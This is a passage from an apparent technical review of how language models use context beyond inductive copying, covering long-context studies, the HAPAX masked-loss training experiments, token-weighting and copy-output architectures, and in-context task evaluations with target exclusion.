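- Rare tokens also improved up to about 5,000 tokens, though only from a perplexity of 1,200 to 1,180, which is less than 0.02 nats. With still more text, the improvement vanished.
- Tokens that appeared nowhere in the preceding text improved up to about 5,000 tokens as well.

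The last result matters most here because a model can't copy a token that isn't there, whether by induction or in the cruder way. The extra text must have helped in some other way, such as by indicating the book's subject or style. These tokens made up roughly a sixth of the sample, about 36,000 in all, but their improvement was too small to move the overall average.

Sun and colleagues also found a case where the model went beyond copying. In the novel *Keith of the Border*, it predicted the heading "Chapter V" from a "Chapter IV" about 2,300 tokens earlier. Inductive copying would have predicted "IV". When the researchers changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", copying would have given the right answer, but the model's loss on "V" rose by more than 10 nats. The model had apparently learned to continue the count. This is a single example, and the researchers considered such cases too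 rare to study at scale.

Other tests showed that the model used little of the distant text. Shuffling the words more than 2,000 tokens back made almost no difference to overall perplexity. When Sun and colleagues pasted an exact copy of the coming passage into the context, the model made good use of the copy if it was within the last 512 tokens, but not if it was more than 2,000 tokens away. But removing distant occurrences of a word made that word harder to predict. So at long range, the model seems to have tracked which words had appeared but lost most of their order, which is closer to the crude form of copying than to induction.

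This was one fairly small model from 2021, and later models benefit more from long contexts. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that prediction kept improving even with 32,000 tokens of context. It also found that a large share of tokens became more likely with the distant text, whereas Sun and colleagues had found only small groups of tokens that benefited.

### Which features of the text help

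O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, asked what a model would lose if the earlier text kept only some of its features. A model trained on normal text may do badly on shuffled text just because it has never seen any, so they trained a new model for each kind of altered text to let it learn to use the features that remained.

They gave the models 512 extra tokens of context and altered only those. If $L_{\text{none}}$ is the loss without the extra tokens, $L_{\text{full}}$ the loss with the original version and $L_{\text{altered}}$ the loss with the altered one, the share of usable information lost is

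$$A = \frac{L_{\text{altered}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

A value of 0 means the alteration did no harm, and a value of 1 means it made the extra text useless. O'Connor and Andreas calculated this value separately for the 256 tokens directly after the altered text and for the next 256.

| Alteration of the extra text | Lost on the first 256 tokens | Lost on the next 256 tokens |
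|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle groups of three words across the whole text | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle groups of three words within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle the words within each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Substitute the 512 tokens that came before | 55% | 69% |

The last row is evidence against the idea that context helps mainly by indicating what a text is about. Slightly earlier text from the same article usually has the same subject, but it was much less useful. Names explain more of the benefit but still leave about a third unexplained.

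Shuffling all the words breaks up nearly every pair of words that inductive copying could use, yet the extra text kept 59% of its value on the first 256 tokens. Much of this seems to come from something other than induction, but part may still be copying. O'Connor and Andreas shuffled whole words, so the pieces of a split name stayed together and a model could still complete the name by induction. It could also favour any word that appeared in the shuffled text. On the next 256 tokens, only 16% of the value remained, so word order matters more when the extra text is farther away.

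All these percentages are shares of a small total, since going from 256 to 768 tokens of context lowered perplexity by about 4%, or 0.04 nats. The models also seem to have overfitted, because they predicted their training text noticeably better than new text. On the later tokens, deleting everything except nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs made predictions slightly better than leaving the text intact. O'Connor and Andreas suspect the deletion gave the models less to memorise.

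### Scoring tokens by how much context they need

In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models' predictions of individual tokens with long and short contexts, using three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They took each token that a model predicted correctly and confidently, meaning that the right token was at least 20 percentage points more likely than the runner-up. They then looked for the shortest stretch of preceding text that was enough for the same prediction.

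In documents of up to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough for 75–80% of these predictions. This probably understates the value of context. The test leaves out the tokens that the model got wrong, which are presumably the ones where it most needed context. Also, a short stretch of text may be enough for the right prediction, while a longer one makes it more certain. The model needed more text when Vakilian and colleagues required all its probabilities to be very close to those it gave with the full context.

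A measure called LongPPL looks at the opposite end of the range. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) explains that it counts only tokens that benefit clearly from long context and that a reference model predicts well when it has the full text. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) gives a concrete version, which compares the full text with the last 4,096 tokens:

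$$\ell_{\text{full}} < 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \ell_{\text{local}} - \ell_{\text{full}} > 2$$

Here $\ell_{\text{full}}$ and $\ell_{\text{local}}$ are the reference model's losses on the token with and without the distant text. To qualify, a token must become at least seven times as likely with the distant text. In US government reports of about 32,000 tokens each, only 1.42% of tokens did, while 25.2% were easy to predict with the full text but slightly easier without the distant part.

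These tokens are few, but they seem to be important. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that several groups found no relation between a model's ordinary perplexity on long texts and how well it understands them, whereas LongPPL does track performance on long-context tasks.

*Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) uses a similar comparison, between a long-context model and a short-context one, to train a model. A token gets more weight in training the more the two models' predictions for it differ, whichever model predicts it better.

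However, none of these scores distinguishes copying from other uses of context. A name that last appeared 10,000 tokens ago is the kind of token that becomes much more likely when the model has the full text, so LongPPL may well measure mostly copying. Researchers could check this by applying the pair rule to the same tokens. Those that depend heavily on distant text but don't complete an earlier pair would be good places to look for what models learn beyond induction.

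### Positions where copying gives the wrong answer

The pair rule has a weakness that follows from its definition rather than from a published measurement. Whether a position counts as copyable depends on the true next token, which the model doesn't have when it predicts. The non-extractive positions therefore include all those where the model has something to copy but the copy is wrong.

When the model predicts "secret" in the example, an induction head attends to "son" because "son" followed the earlier "a". Suppose the model puts a probability of 0.6 on "son". If the probabilities of all other tokens shrink in proportion, "secret" gets only 0.4 times the probability it would otherwise have had, which adds $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$ nats to the loss. The "Mrs Potter" example from Olsson and colleagues is a case of this.

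Copying can still be a good policy overall. Suppose the copy is right in 60% of such cases, and a model without induction would give the right token a probability of 0.05. Copying then lowers the loss by about 2.5 nats when it is right and raises it by 0.92 when it is wrong, for an average reduction of more than 1 nat. But the rule puts the successes in one group and the failures in the other, so anyone who looks only at non-extractive positions finds that copying made the model worse.

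This selection effect complicates the comparison between an ordinary model and one trained without reward for copying, because wrong copies add less to the second model's loss. Şahin and colleagues found that the ordinary model had the higher loss on non-extractive positions. It may be worse at using context in other ways, or its loss may be higher only because it copies at the wrong moments.

Wrong copies could also hide a jump in the token-loss difference on non-extractive positions. When induction heads form, the harm from wrong copies should appear as suddenly as the benefit of right ones. It should be greater at position 500 than at position 50, because a token at position 500 is more likely to have appeared earlier in the context. If some other use of context improved abruptly at the same time, the two changes could partly cancel out and the curve might look smooth. The gradual curve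 is therefore good evidence that copying produces the jump in the usual measure, but weaker evidence that everything else develops gradually. The rise itself is harder to explain away, because wrong copies would reduce it.

A fairer method would first ask whether the text offers anything to copy, and only then whether the copy is right. Let $F_j$ be the set of tokens that have followed earlier occurrences of the current token:

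$$F_j = \{\, x_i : 1 < i < j,\; x_{i-1} = x_{j-1} \,\}$$

Every position after the first then belongs to one of three groups:

| Group | Definition | Tokens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier match | $F_j$ is empty | first "Dursleys", first "had", first "a", "son", "and", second "the" |
| Match is right | $F_j$ contains the true token | second "Dursleys", second "had", second "a" |
| Match is wrong | $F_j$ contains only other tokens | "secret" |

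Whether a position has an earlier match depends only on the text before it, so sorting positions this way doesn't favour either model. Where there is no match, exact induction can neither help nor hurt, so a lower loss must come from something else. Where there is a match, the cases where it predicts the right next token and those where it predicts the wrong one together show whether copying lowers the loss overall. If the ordinary model's higher loss came entirely from wrong matches, it would be a result of copying and not a sign that the model lacks other abilities.

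The split is less clear in long texts, where the current token may have had several different successors. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) measured how well models repeat rare pairs, counting a pair only if its first token had not appeared in between with a different successor. Among pairs that recurred after 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, 740 met this condition and 1,873 did not. When the conflicting cases were included, every model's predictions worsened more steeply with distance. So "match is right" covers both clear cases and cases where the most recent match points to the wrong token, and it would be better to report them separately.

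Positions without any earlier match aren't typical of ordinary text. They come directly after a token that is new to the text, and late in a document most new tokens are rare. Researchers can still fairly compare two models on the same positions, but comparing position 50 with position 500 is fair only if they hold the tokens fixed and vary the amount of context, as Sun and colleagues did.

Positions where induction would copy the wrong token can also provide unusually clear evidence of learning beyond copying. In "Chapter V", for example, induction would predict "IV" after "Chapter", because "IV" followed it last time. If more text makes the correct token more likely at such a position, the model has gained something from its context despite the wrong match.

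## What happens when a model is trained without reward for copying?

Sorting the positions in a text is a limited method, because copying affects an ordinary model's predictions even where the copy is wrong. Researchers can instead change the training so that it gives little reward for copying, then test what the model can still do. Şahin and colleagues did this with a method they call HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

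### The masked loss

In ordinary training, every position counts towards the loss. HAPAX leaves out the induction-predictable ones. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of positions that complete an earlier pair and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of all other positions, the training loss on a text is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HAPAX}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{U}}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

The text stays the same, so the model still reads the second "Dursleys" and can use it to predict later words, but it gets no reward for predicting that repeated word.

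Şahin and colleagues trained three models with one billion parameters each, using the settings of Pythia, a public family of models for studying how training works. Each model read 41.7 billion tokens in 19,900 steps, about twice the commonly recommended amount for models of this size. Vanilla is the ordinary model. HAPAX excludes exact matches from the loss, which removes 31.7% of the tokens. Thresholded-HAPAX also excludes near-matches, which raises the share to 52.5%. Because it excludes so many tokens, the researchers treat Thresholded-HAPAX as a stress test.

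The main comparison uses a single random seed, so Vanilla and HAPAX start from identical weights. Similar trends appeared in runs with two more seeds on different hardware and in a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters.

### Why simpler interventions failed

The researchers first tried to suppress the heads directly. They added a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the average prefix-matching score of all the attention heads:

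$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{penalty}} = \lambda\,\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{PrefixMatching}(l,h)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of heads per layer and $\lambda$ is the penalty strength. When the score was computed on synthetic random sequences, the model learned to avoid the attention pattern on those sequences but kept copying in natural text.

They then computed the penalty on the training text. The prefix-matching score fell on both kinds of text, but the model could still repeat random sequences. Its heads had begun to attend to the position next to the one the score measures. In "Mrs Petrov missed the train", they would attend to "missed" instead of "Petrov". This probably works because the previous-token head also stores the name at "missed".

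The researchers also tried resetting a head's weights to random values whenever its prefix-matching score passed 0.3. Induction heads formed again, and a model with 160 million parameters ended up with three times as many induction heads as it had without the resets. When the researchers also reset the optimiser's stored information about those heads, which helps determine how far each weight moves at each step, training stalled and prefix-matching scores rose in every head.

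So as long as the training text rewards copying, models tend to learn some way to copy. Şahin and colleagues liken this to reward hacking, in which a system meets the literal terms of an objective while defeating its purpose. The penalty experiment also shows that a model with a low prefix-matching score may still be able to copy, so researchers need to test copying directly.

### How far copying fell

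For that test, the researchers gave each model 1,000 sequences of 25 random tokens, repeated each sequence without its last token, and checked whether the model predicted the missing one. By the end of training, HAPAX's accuracy was 66% lower than Vanilla's, and Thresholded-HAPAX's was 89% lower.

A model that skips almost a third of its training targets might copy badly just because it has learned less. To check this, Şahin and colleagues trained a control model that skipped the same number of positions in each context, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, accuracy was 93.7% for Vanilla, 93.5% for this Random-Masked model and 13.3% for HAPAX. Skipping random targets made almost no difference, so the choice of positions must be responsible for HAPAX's low accuracy. The control run stopped at step 5,000 to save computation, but Vanilla had clearly learned to copy by then.

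The figures also suggest that HAPAX regained some copying ability later in training. Its accuracy was 86% below Vanilla's at step 5,000 and 66% below at the end. If Vanilla still got about 94% right at the end, HAPAX would have risen from 13% to roughly 32%, and Thresholded-HAPAX would have finished at about 10%. HAPAX can therefore still copy weakly, so Thresholded-HAPAX is the better test of what a model can do with hardly any copying.

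The results on natural text were odder. When the researchers repeated Wikipedia passages in the same way, HAPAX's accuracy rose at first and then declined. The peak was no higher than its early accuracy on passages it saw only once, so the rise probably came from better general knowledge of English. Şahin and colleagues attribute the decline to a growing incentive not to repeat natural text.

### What the matching heads do with what they find

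Only one of HAPAX's 128 attention heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in Vanilla. But a head can attend to the right token without copying it, so the researchers also examined the output of the ten highest-scoring heads in each model.

Şahin and colleagues used a method called the logit lens. A transformer normally converts its residual stream into logits only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the output of a single head, which shows roughly which tokens that output makes more likely. The token to be copied was among the top few less often in HAPAX than in Vanilla, and less often still in Thresholded-HAPAX, even though these heads attend to that token.

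The logit lens measures only a head's direct effect on the prediction, not its effect through later layers, so the researchers also ran an ablation. They replaced each head's output at the final position with its average over 10,000 texts and measured the change in the probability of the correct token. They left earlier positions alone because changing those would also have erased the information that previous-token heads write there.

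In HAPAX, six of the ten heads that are best at finding the token that would complete the pattern then make that token less likely, compared with two of the ten in Vanilla. Researchers had already found such heads in ordinary models and called them anti-induction heads.

### What the training cost

HAPAX was much worse than Vanilla at predicting ordinary text. At step 5,000, its loss on held-out text was 3.76 nats, compared with 2.67 for Vanilla and 2.70 for the Random-Masked model. The 1.09-nat gap between HAPAX and Vanilla means that HAPAX gave the correct token about a third as much probability as Vanilla did, on average (geometric mean).

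HAPAX's token-loss difference also turned negative, meaning that it ended up predicting the 500th token of a text worse than the 50th, as if the extra context hurt its predictions. In the two extra runs, the difference stayed near zero for the first 1,800 steps and then declined steadily.

HAPAX also did worse on most extractive tasks, where the answer appears in the prompt. The difference from Vanilla was statistically significant on 24 of the 28 tasks, and Vanilla was better on 23 of those. Average accuracy over all 28 was 51% for Vanilla and 30% for HAPAX. The 2.8-billion-parameter HAPAX model did significantly worse than its Vanilla counterpart on every one of them. The damage was uneven, as these results from the one-billion-parameter models show:

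| Extractive task | Vanilla | HAPAX | Thresholded-HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the first of three items | 94.9% | 19.1% | 30.7% |
| Give the last of three items | 65.6% | 46.5% | 53.6% |
| Find the person's name in a sentence | 72.0% | 19.9% | 25.8% |
| Find the colour in a list with animals (three items) | 63.4% | 60.2% | 18.6% |
| Find the concept in a list with objects (five items) | 45.3% | 52.2% | 18.3% |

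Picking one of the three items at random would give the first item a third of the time, so 19.1% is well below chance. Induction doesn't solve this task, so HAPAX training seems to have damaged a broader ability to reuse words from the prompt, not just the ability to copy pairs.

HAPAX did better than Vanilla on one test of fluency, though. Şahin and colleagues gave both models the first 20 tokens of various texts and had them continue for up to 128 tokens. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, rated 100 continuations from each as not fluent, somewhat fluent or fluent. It rated 84% of Vanilla's as not fluent. The researchers report that HAPAX produced somewhat fluent text "70% more times", which could mean either a ratio or a difference in percentage points.

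In the paper's examples, Vanilla soon got stuck repeating itself, while HAPAX continued the story. Small models often get stuck in such loops, and a different method of choosing tokens from the model's probabilities might have prevented many of them. The examples are therefore stronger evidence that HAPAX is less repetitive than they are that it writes better.

### The masked loss also punishes copying

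HAPAX's masking rule implies a stronger effect on copying than just removing the reward for it. The argument below is a deduction from the rule, not an experimental result, although Şahin and colleagues do say that HAPAX discourages repeated sequences.

Let $F_j$ again be the set of tokens that have followed earlier occurrences of the current token. If the true next token is in $F_j$, the position completes an earlier pair, and HAPAX leaves it out of the loss. So if the current token has occurred before and the position still counts toward the loss, every token in $F_j$ is a wrong prediction.

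The effect on training follows from the gradient of the loss. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, then at a position that counts

$$\frac{\partial L_j}{\partial z_v} = p(v) - \mathbf{1}[v = x_j]$$

where the last term is 1 if $v$ is the correct token and 0 otherwise. For an earlier continuation, that term is always 0. The derivative is then just $p(v)$, which is positive, so the gradient at that position always pushes the logit down. In ordinary training, the positions where copying works push it back up, but HAPAX has removed them.

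We can also work out what an ideal HAPAX model would predict. Let $P(v)$ be the true probability that $v$ comes next, given the text so far. Ignoring a small effect from dividing by the number of positions that count, the predictions that minimise the masked loss are

$$q(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v \in F_j \\[4pt] \dfrac{P(v)}{1-\sum_{u\in F_j}P(u)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose that "Mrs Petrov" has appeared in a novel, and that the word after the next "Mrs" has a 90% chance of being "Petrov" and a 2% chance of being "Potter". An ideal ordinary model would give these names probabilities of 0.90 and 0.02, while an ideal HAPAX model would give them 0 and 0.20. A model that hadn't learned to copy might instead give "Petrov" the small probability it has after "Mrs" in English generally.

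To avoid "Petrov", the model has to find the earlier "Mrs" and identify what followed it. An induction head does the same matching, but here the output has to lower the token's logit instead of raising it. That would explain why HAPAX still has some heads with high prefix-matching scores and why six of the top ten suppress the correct token.

The penalty probably applies to a large share of the training data. According to *Copy-Paste Language Models*, about 60% of tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, have already appeared in the preceding text. If the same were true of HAPAX's training text, about 60% of positions would have an earlier match. The match is right at 31.7% of positions, which leaves about 28% of all positions, or roughly 40% of those that count toward the loss. This estimate is crude because FineWeb-Edu is a different collection and the 60% figure uses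 contexts twice as long.

HAPAX also seems to give copyable tokens less probability than a model that merely didn't copy would. It had a slightly lower loss than Vanilla on non-extractive tokens at positions 50 and 500. If it was no worse on non-extractive tokens at step 5,000 either, the entire gap of 1.09 nats must come from the copyable tokens. Since 31.7% of tokens are copyable, the gap is at least 3.4 nats per copyable token, so HAPAX gave these tokens a probability of about 3% or less on average. But many repeated pairs are common phrases like "of the", which a model should predict fairly well without copying.

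The negative token-loss difference suggests the same thing. On samples without copyable tokens, HAPAX's difference was positive and higher than Vanilla's. The negative overall difference must therefore come from the copyable tokens, which were either harder to predict than the rest or became harder to predict as the text went on. A penalty would cause both, because the model has more earlier continuations to avoid as the text gets longer.

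The Random-Masked control can't detect this effect. It skips positions without regard to whether copying would have been right there, so copying pays off as often as before among the positions that count. The control does show that the number of missing targets isn't the problem, but it can't separate a lack of reward from a penalty. A better control would leave the earlier continuations out of the calculation at the positions that count:

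$$L_j = -\log\frac{p(x_j)}{1-\sum_{v\in F_j}p(v)}$$

This loss doesn't depend on how much probability the model gives to the earlier continuations, so it would neither reward nor punish copying them. It would also keep the same training positions as HAPAX.

HAPAX can still be used to test whether other abilities need copying. If an ability survives in a model that training pushed away from copying, that is arguably even stronger evidence that the ability doesn't depend on copying. But HAPAX's poor results on random repetition don't show that the model lacks the matching half of the induction circuit, which other abilities might still use. The drops in HAPAX's performance probably also overstate what a model would lose if it never learned to copy. HAPAX's lower loss on non-extractive positions partly follows from how it was trained, and wrong copies also raise Vanilla's loss there.

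The penalty also affects few-shot scores. A model that avoids whatever followed earlier colons is at a disadvantage when the right answer repeats an earlier label, and at an advantage when the examples do not include the right answer.

### Changing the weight of tokens in a tiny model

HAPAX uses a fixed rule to decide which tokens to leave out. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) instead measured which training tokens were most closely connected to the induction circuit, then changed how much those tokens counted in training. Their model has only three million parameters, with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs.

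They used a measure called susceptibility, which estimates how an attention head would respond if training put slightly more weight on a particular token. For head $C$ and a token $y$ that follows the text $x$, it is

$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\text{Cov}\left[\phi_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L\right]$$

The researchers estimate it by sampling many slightly altered versions of the trained head. For each version, $\phi_C$ is the change in the model's overall loss, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on the one token and $L$ is the overall loss. The covariance measures whether the token gets harder or easier to predict, relative to the rest of the text, as changes to the head raise the overall loss.

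Each token gets 16 such numbers, one per head. Wang and Murfet applied principal component analysis to them, and the second component roughly separates tokens that complete a repeated pair from tokens that end a word. In a biology abstract, for example, rare technical terms stood out strongly, but only from their second appearance onward.

The researchers then trained four new models at each of four weights, counting the tokens with the strongest induction scores zero, one, two or four times as much as usual. Induction heads hardly formed when those tokens didn't count at all, and they formed earlier and had higher prefix-matching scores when the tokens counted two or four times as much. The ordinary models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with the fourfold weight often had three. Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern, so in this small model both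 halves of the circuit seem to depend on the reward for copying.

Wang and Murfet found that giving induction tokens no weight also somewhat changed the average susceptibilities for word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. Increasing the weight mostly just made the change in induction happen earlier. The effect on other tokens is a reason to be careful with HAPAX too, because removing the reward for copying may change how a model processes tokens that have little to do with copying.

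But a change in susceptibility isn't the same as a loss of ability, and Wang and Murfet say the link to behaviour needs more study. Their models also trained on the same text about five times, unlike most language models. The argument about a hidden penalty probably applies here too. A token's score depends partly on whether it repeats what came before, so removing high-scoring tokens tends to remove successful copies while leaving many failures.

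### Giving copying its own output

In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, the researchers made copying easier. A normal transformer uses one final layer to produce logits for its entire vocabulary, whether or not the next token is a copy. They added a second output that points to an earlier position and proposes the token found there. The final prediction is a mixture of the two:

$$p(v) = (1-\lambda_t)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda_t \sum_{\tau\le t,\; x_\tau=v}\alpha_t(\tau)$$

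Here $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual prediction, $\alpha_t(\tau)$ is the share of the copy output's attention on position $\tau$, and $\lambda_t$ is the share of the prediction that comes from copying. The model learns from the ordinary loss when to copy, with no labels or extra reward.

The models trained this way had 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In the largest ones, only four attention heads counted as induction heads when tested on a sequence of 64 random tokens followed by its repeat, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models of the same size. Yet the versions that could attend to the whole context copied random sequences almost perfectly at every length tested, while the ordinary models got worse as the repeat moved farther away. At the longest distance, one ordinary model did worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary. A model with few induction heads can therefore still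 copy well if another component can do the copying.

The new models also predicted tokens better than the ordinary model when they weren't copying. The researchers grouped tokens by how strongly the new model chose the copy output, and its loss was lower than the ordinary model's in every group, including the one where it hardly used the copy output.

The researchers favour an explanation based on how the error signal travels back through the network during training, over the possibility that attention heads no longer needed for copying became free to do other work. The signal has to pass back through the final layer, which compresses it from one value per vocabulary token (about 49,000) into a much smaller vector. In their smallest models, this removed more than 99% of the signal, as measured by its norm. The copy output gives the signal a second, less compressed route into the rest of the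 network.

To test this, they blocked the second route but kept the copy output, and the improvement over an ordinary model fell from 0.031 nats to 0.008. They also trained models on individual bytes instead of tokens. These models have a vocabulary of only 257 entries, so the final layer doesn't compress the signal in this way, and the copy output brought no improvement.

Blocking the signal doesn't rule out the idea that the copy output frees attention heads for other work. The copy output supplied only 3.6% of the blocked model's prediction on average, instead of 9.1%, so the model's attention heads may have had to do more of the copying again. The byte-level result is stronger evidence against this idea, because the copy output supplied about 11% of the prediction and still didn't help. Both tests used single runs of small models, though.

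Unlike HAPAX, these models still get the full reward for copying, so they can't show what a model would learn without that reward. However, they predict uncopied tokens well with only a few induction heads, which makes it less likely that those predictions depend on having a dozen or more.

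## Which in-context abilities survive when copying is suppressed?

HAPAX, the model trained without loss on positions that induction could predict, repeats random sequences far less accurately than Vanilla, the ordinary model, and does worse on most tasks whose answer is in the prompt. But it does nearly as well on abstractive tasks, where the model has to supply the answer itself. When Şahin and colleagues tested both one-billion-parameter models on 34 of these tasks, Vanilla averaged 20.6% correct and HAPAX averaged 19.5%. This suggests that not all uses of context depend on inductive copying.

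The models nearly tie overall, but with large differences in both directions. Some of these differences probably reflect ability, but others come from how each model treats answers already shown in the prompt.

### The tasks and the scoring

Of the 34 tasks, 26 come from the collection in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, and the other eight ask for the English translation of a single word. They fall into five families:

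- Algorithmic (8 tasks): apply a rule to the letters of a word, such as capitalising it or counting its letters.
- Linguistic (4 tasks): give a verb's past tense, a noun's plural, a synonym or an antonym.
- Knowledge (11 tasks): recall a fact, such as a country's capital or an athlete's sport.
- Translation (8 tasks): translate a word from Chinese, French, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Polish, Portuguese or Spanish.
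- Sentence-level (3 tasks): judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, name the topic of a news article, or answer a multiple-choice question.

Every prompt contains five randomly chosen worked examples followed by one new question. The number of questions per task ranges from 93 for currencies to 5,000 for news topics.

To decide whether two models really differ on a task, Şahin and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores every question that both models get right or both get wrong. If $b$ is the number of questions that only Vanilla answers correctly and $c$ the number that only HAPAX does, the usual test statistic is

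$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If two models are equally good, each should be right in about half of the cases where only one of them is right, which keeps this number small. On the past-tense task, for example, HAPAX got 67 more of the 293 verbs right than Vanilla, so $c - b = 67$.

With 34 tasks and a 5% threshold, one or two differences would look significant by chance even if the models were equally good. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant differences to 5%.

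However, the test compares one trained HAPAX model with one trained Vanilla model. A significant result means that these two models differ on such questions, but it doesn't show that another pair of training runs would differ in the same way.

### Passing a task by repeating labels

The answer to an abstractive question isn't supposed to be in the prompt, but in some tasks it usually is. One task gives the name of a professional musician and asks for the instrument. The dataset has only four different answers. If they were equally common, the right one would appear among five random examples 76% of the time:

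$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^5 \approx 0.76$$

Repeating one of the five instruments at random, without using any information about the musicians, would give the right answer 25% of the time, or more often if some instruments are more common than others. Vanilla scored 23.9%.

To remove this shortcut, the researchers reran all the tasks with target exclusion, which means that none of the five examples had the same answer as the question. Vanilla's score on the instrument task fell to 0.0%. Its earlier correct answers seem to have come from repeating instruments in the examples, with no sign that it could match musicians to their instruments.

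Other tasks have the same problem, though less obviously. One asks for the second letter of a word as a capital. It has 27 possible answers, but the four most common are correct for about 60% of the questions. Vanilla's score on this task fell from 11.9% to 0.3%.

Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026) describe a similar "copying bias" in large language models, which sometimes copy an answer from the examples instead of working out the pattern. They used a synthetic task to find the neurons that favour copying, and removing them improved performance on a range of few-shot tasks. So an ordinary model's score can also understate its ability, because the model may repeat an earlier answer when it could have produced the right one.

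### Results for the one-billion-parameter models

The figures below are average accuracies at the end of training. "Standard" means randomly chosen examples and "excluded" means target exclusion.

| Family | Vanilla, standard | HAPAX, standard | Vanilla, excluded | HAPAX, excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Linguistic | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
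| Knowledge | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentence-level | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Under standard evaluation, the models differed significantly on 22 tasks, and HAPAX was better on 13 of those. Under target exclusion, they differed on 28 and HAPAX was better on 26. The two exceptions were capitalising a whole word and the multiple-choice questions.

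The sentence-level family is the only one in which HAPAX did drastically worse than Vanilla under standard evaluation. Without its three tasks, HAPAX would score slightly higher than Vanilla even on the standard test, averaging about 20.4% over the remaining 31 tasks compared with about 18.8%. The same three tasks account for more than half of Vanilla's overall drop under target exclusion.

Individual tasks vary much more than the families do. These are standard scores, including those of Thresholded-HAPAX, the stricter model that also got no loss on near-matches:

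| Task | Vanilla | HAPAX | Thresholded-HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 55.3% | 78.2% | 38.9% |
| Singular to plural | 63.9% | 76.6% | 23.4% |
| Antonym | 0.7% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% | 29.1% |
| Next item in a series | 12.4% | 26.7% | 8.9% |
| Capitalise the whole word | 78.2% | 59.0% | 35.9% |
| Spanish to English | 7.0% | 11.7% | 14.2% |
| Sentiment | 64.6% | 17.4% | 0.0% |
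| Musician to instrument | 23.9% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

Naming capitals requires more than exact copying. HAPAX named 80 of 189 correctly, compared with 56 for Vanilla, despite having had fewer training targets. Target exclusion makes almost no difference here, because two countries rarely share a capital.

HAPAX trails Vanilla most clearly at capitalising a whole word, scoring 59.0% to Vanilla's 78.2%. Target exclusion changes neither score, so repeated labels can't be the reason for the gap.

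### The stricter model and the larger one

Thresholded-HAPAX did much worse overall, scoring 10.9% under standard evaluation and 12.8% under target exclusion. It beat Vanilla on 7 of the 24 tasks with significant differences under standard evaluation, and on 16 of 26 under target exclusion. Its training left out more than half of all tokens, including many that copying could not have predicted, so its low scores are hard to attribute to the loss of copying alone.

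The copy-suppressed model named 29.1% of capitals correctly, about the same as Vanilla, although it could hardly repeat a random sequence. Şahin and colleagues argue that a model that was simply undertrained would not score that well on capitals while barely being able to copy, and they treat the result as a proof of concept.

Thresholded-HAPAX also did best at translation, averaging 7.9%, compared with 6.1% for HAPAX and 4.3% for Vanilla. It was significantly better than Vanilla at translating from Chinese, French, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. The researchers think this is because the similarity threshold removes many near-matches within one language but few between languages. Words in different languages usually have dissimilar vectors, so cross-language pairs make up a larger share of the remaining training loss. This explanation also fits the model's large drops in performance on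 plurals, past tenses and capitalised words, where the answer is a close variant of a word in the question.

A simpler explanation is also possible. The translation prompts put both the foreign word and its translation in quotation marks, so a model could mistakenly write the foreign word again. Training that discourages near-repeats might prevent this mistake without improving the model's knowledge of either language. Counting how often each model repeats the foreign word would be an easy check.

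The researchers also trained a Vanilla and a HAPAX model with 2.8 billion parameters on 52.4 billion tokens. HAPAX was ahead under both kinds of evaluation:

| Family (2.8B models) | Vanilla, standard | HAPAX, standard | Vanilla, excluded | HAPAX, excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 25.1% | 30.0% | 23.2% | 34.8% |
| Linguistic | 36.1% | 41.8% | 36.1% | 41.9% |
| Knowledge | 21.4% | 24.9% | 16.5% | 28.3% |
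| Translation | 9.6% | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| Sentence-level | 41.2% | 23.2% | 12.7% | 55.6% |
| All 34 tasks | 23.0% | 25.2% | 18.4% | 30.3% |

Among tasks with significant differences, HAPAX was better on 19 of 27 under standard evaluation and on all 29 under target exclusion. Under target exclusion, it still led on capitals (61.4% against 48.7%), but its lead on past tenses shrank from 23 percentage points to 3 and was no longer significant. On capitalising a whole word, HAPAX trailed under standard evaluation but led under target exclusion (81.3% against 72.8%).

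### When avoiding labels looks like ability

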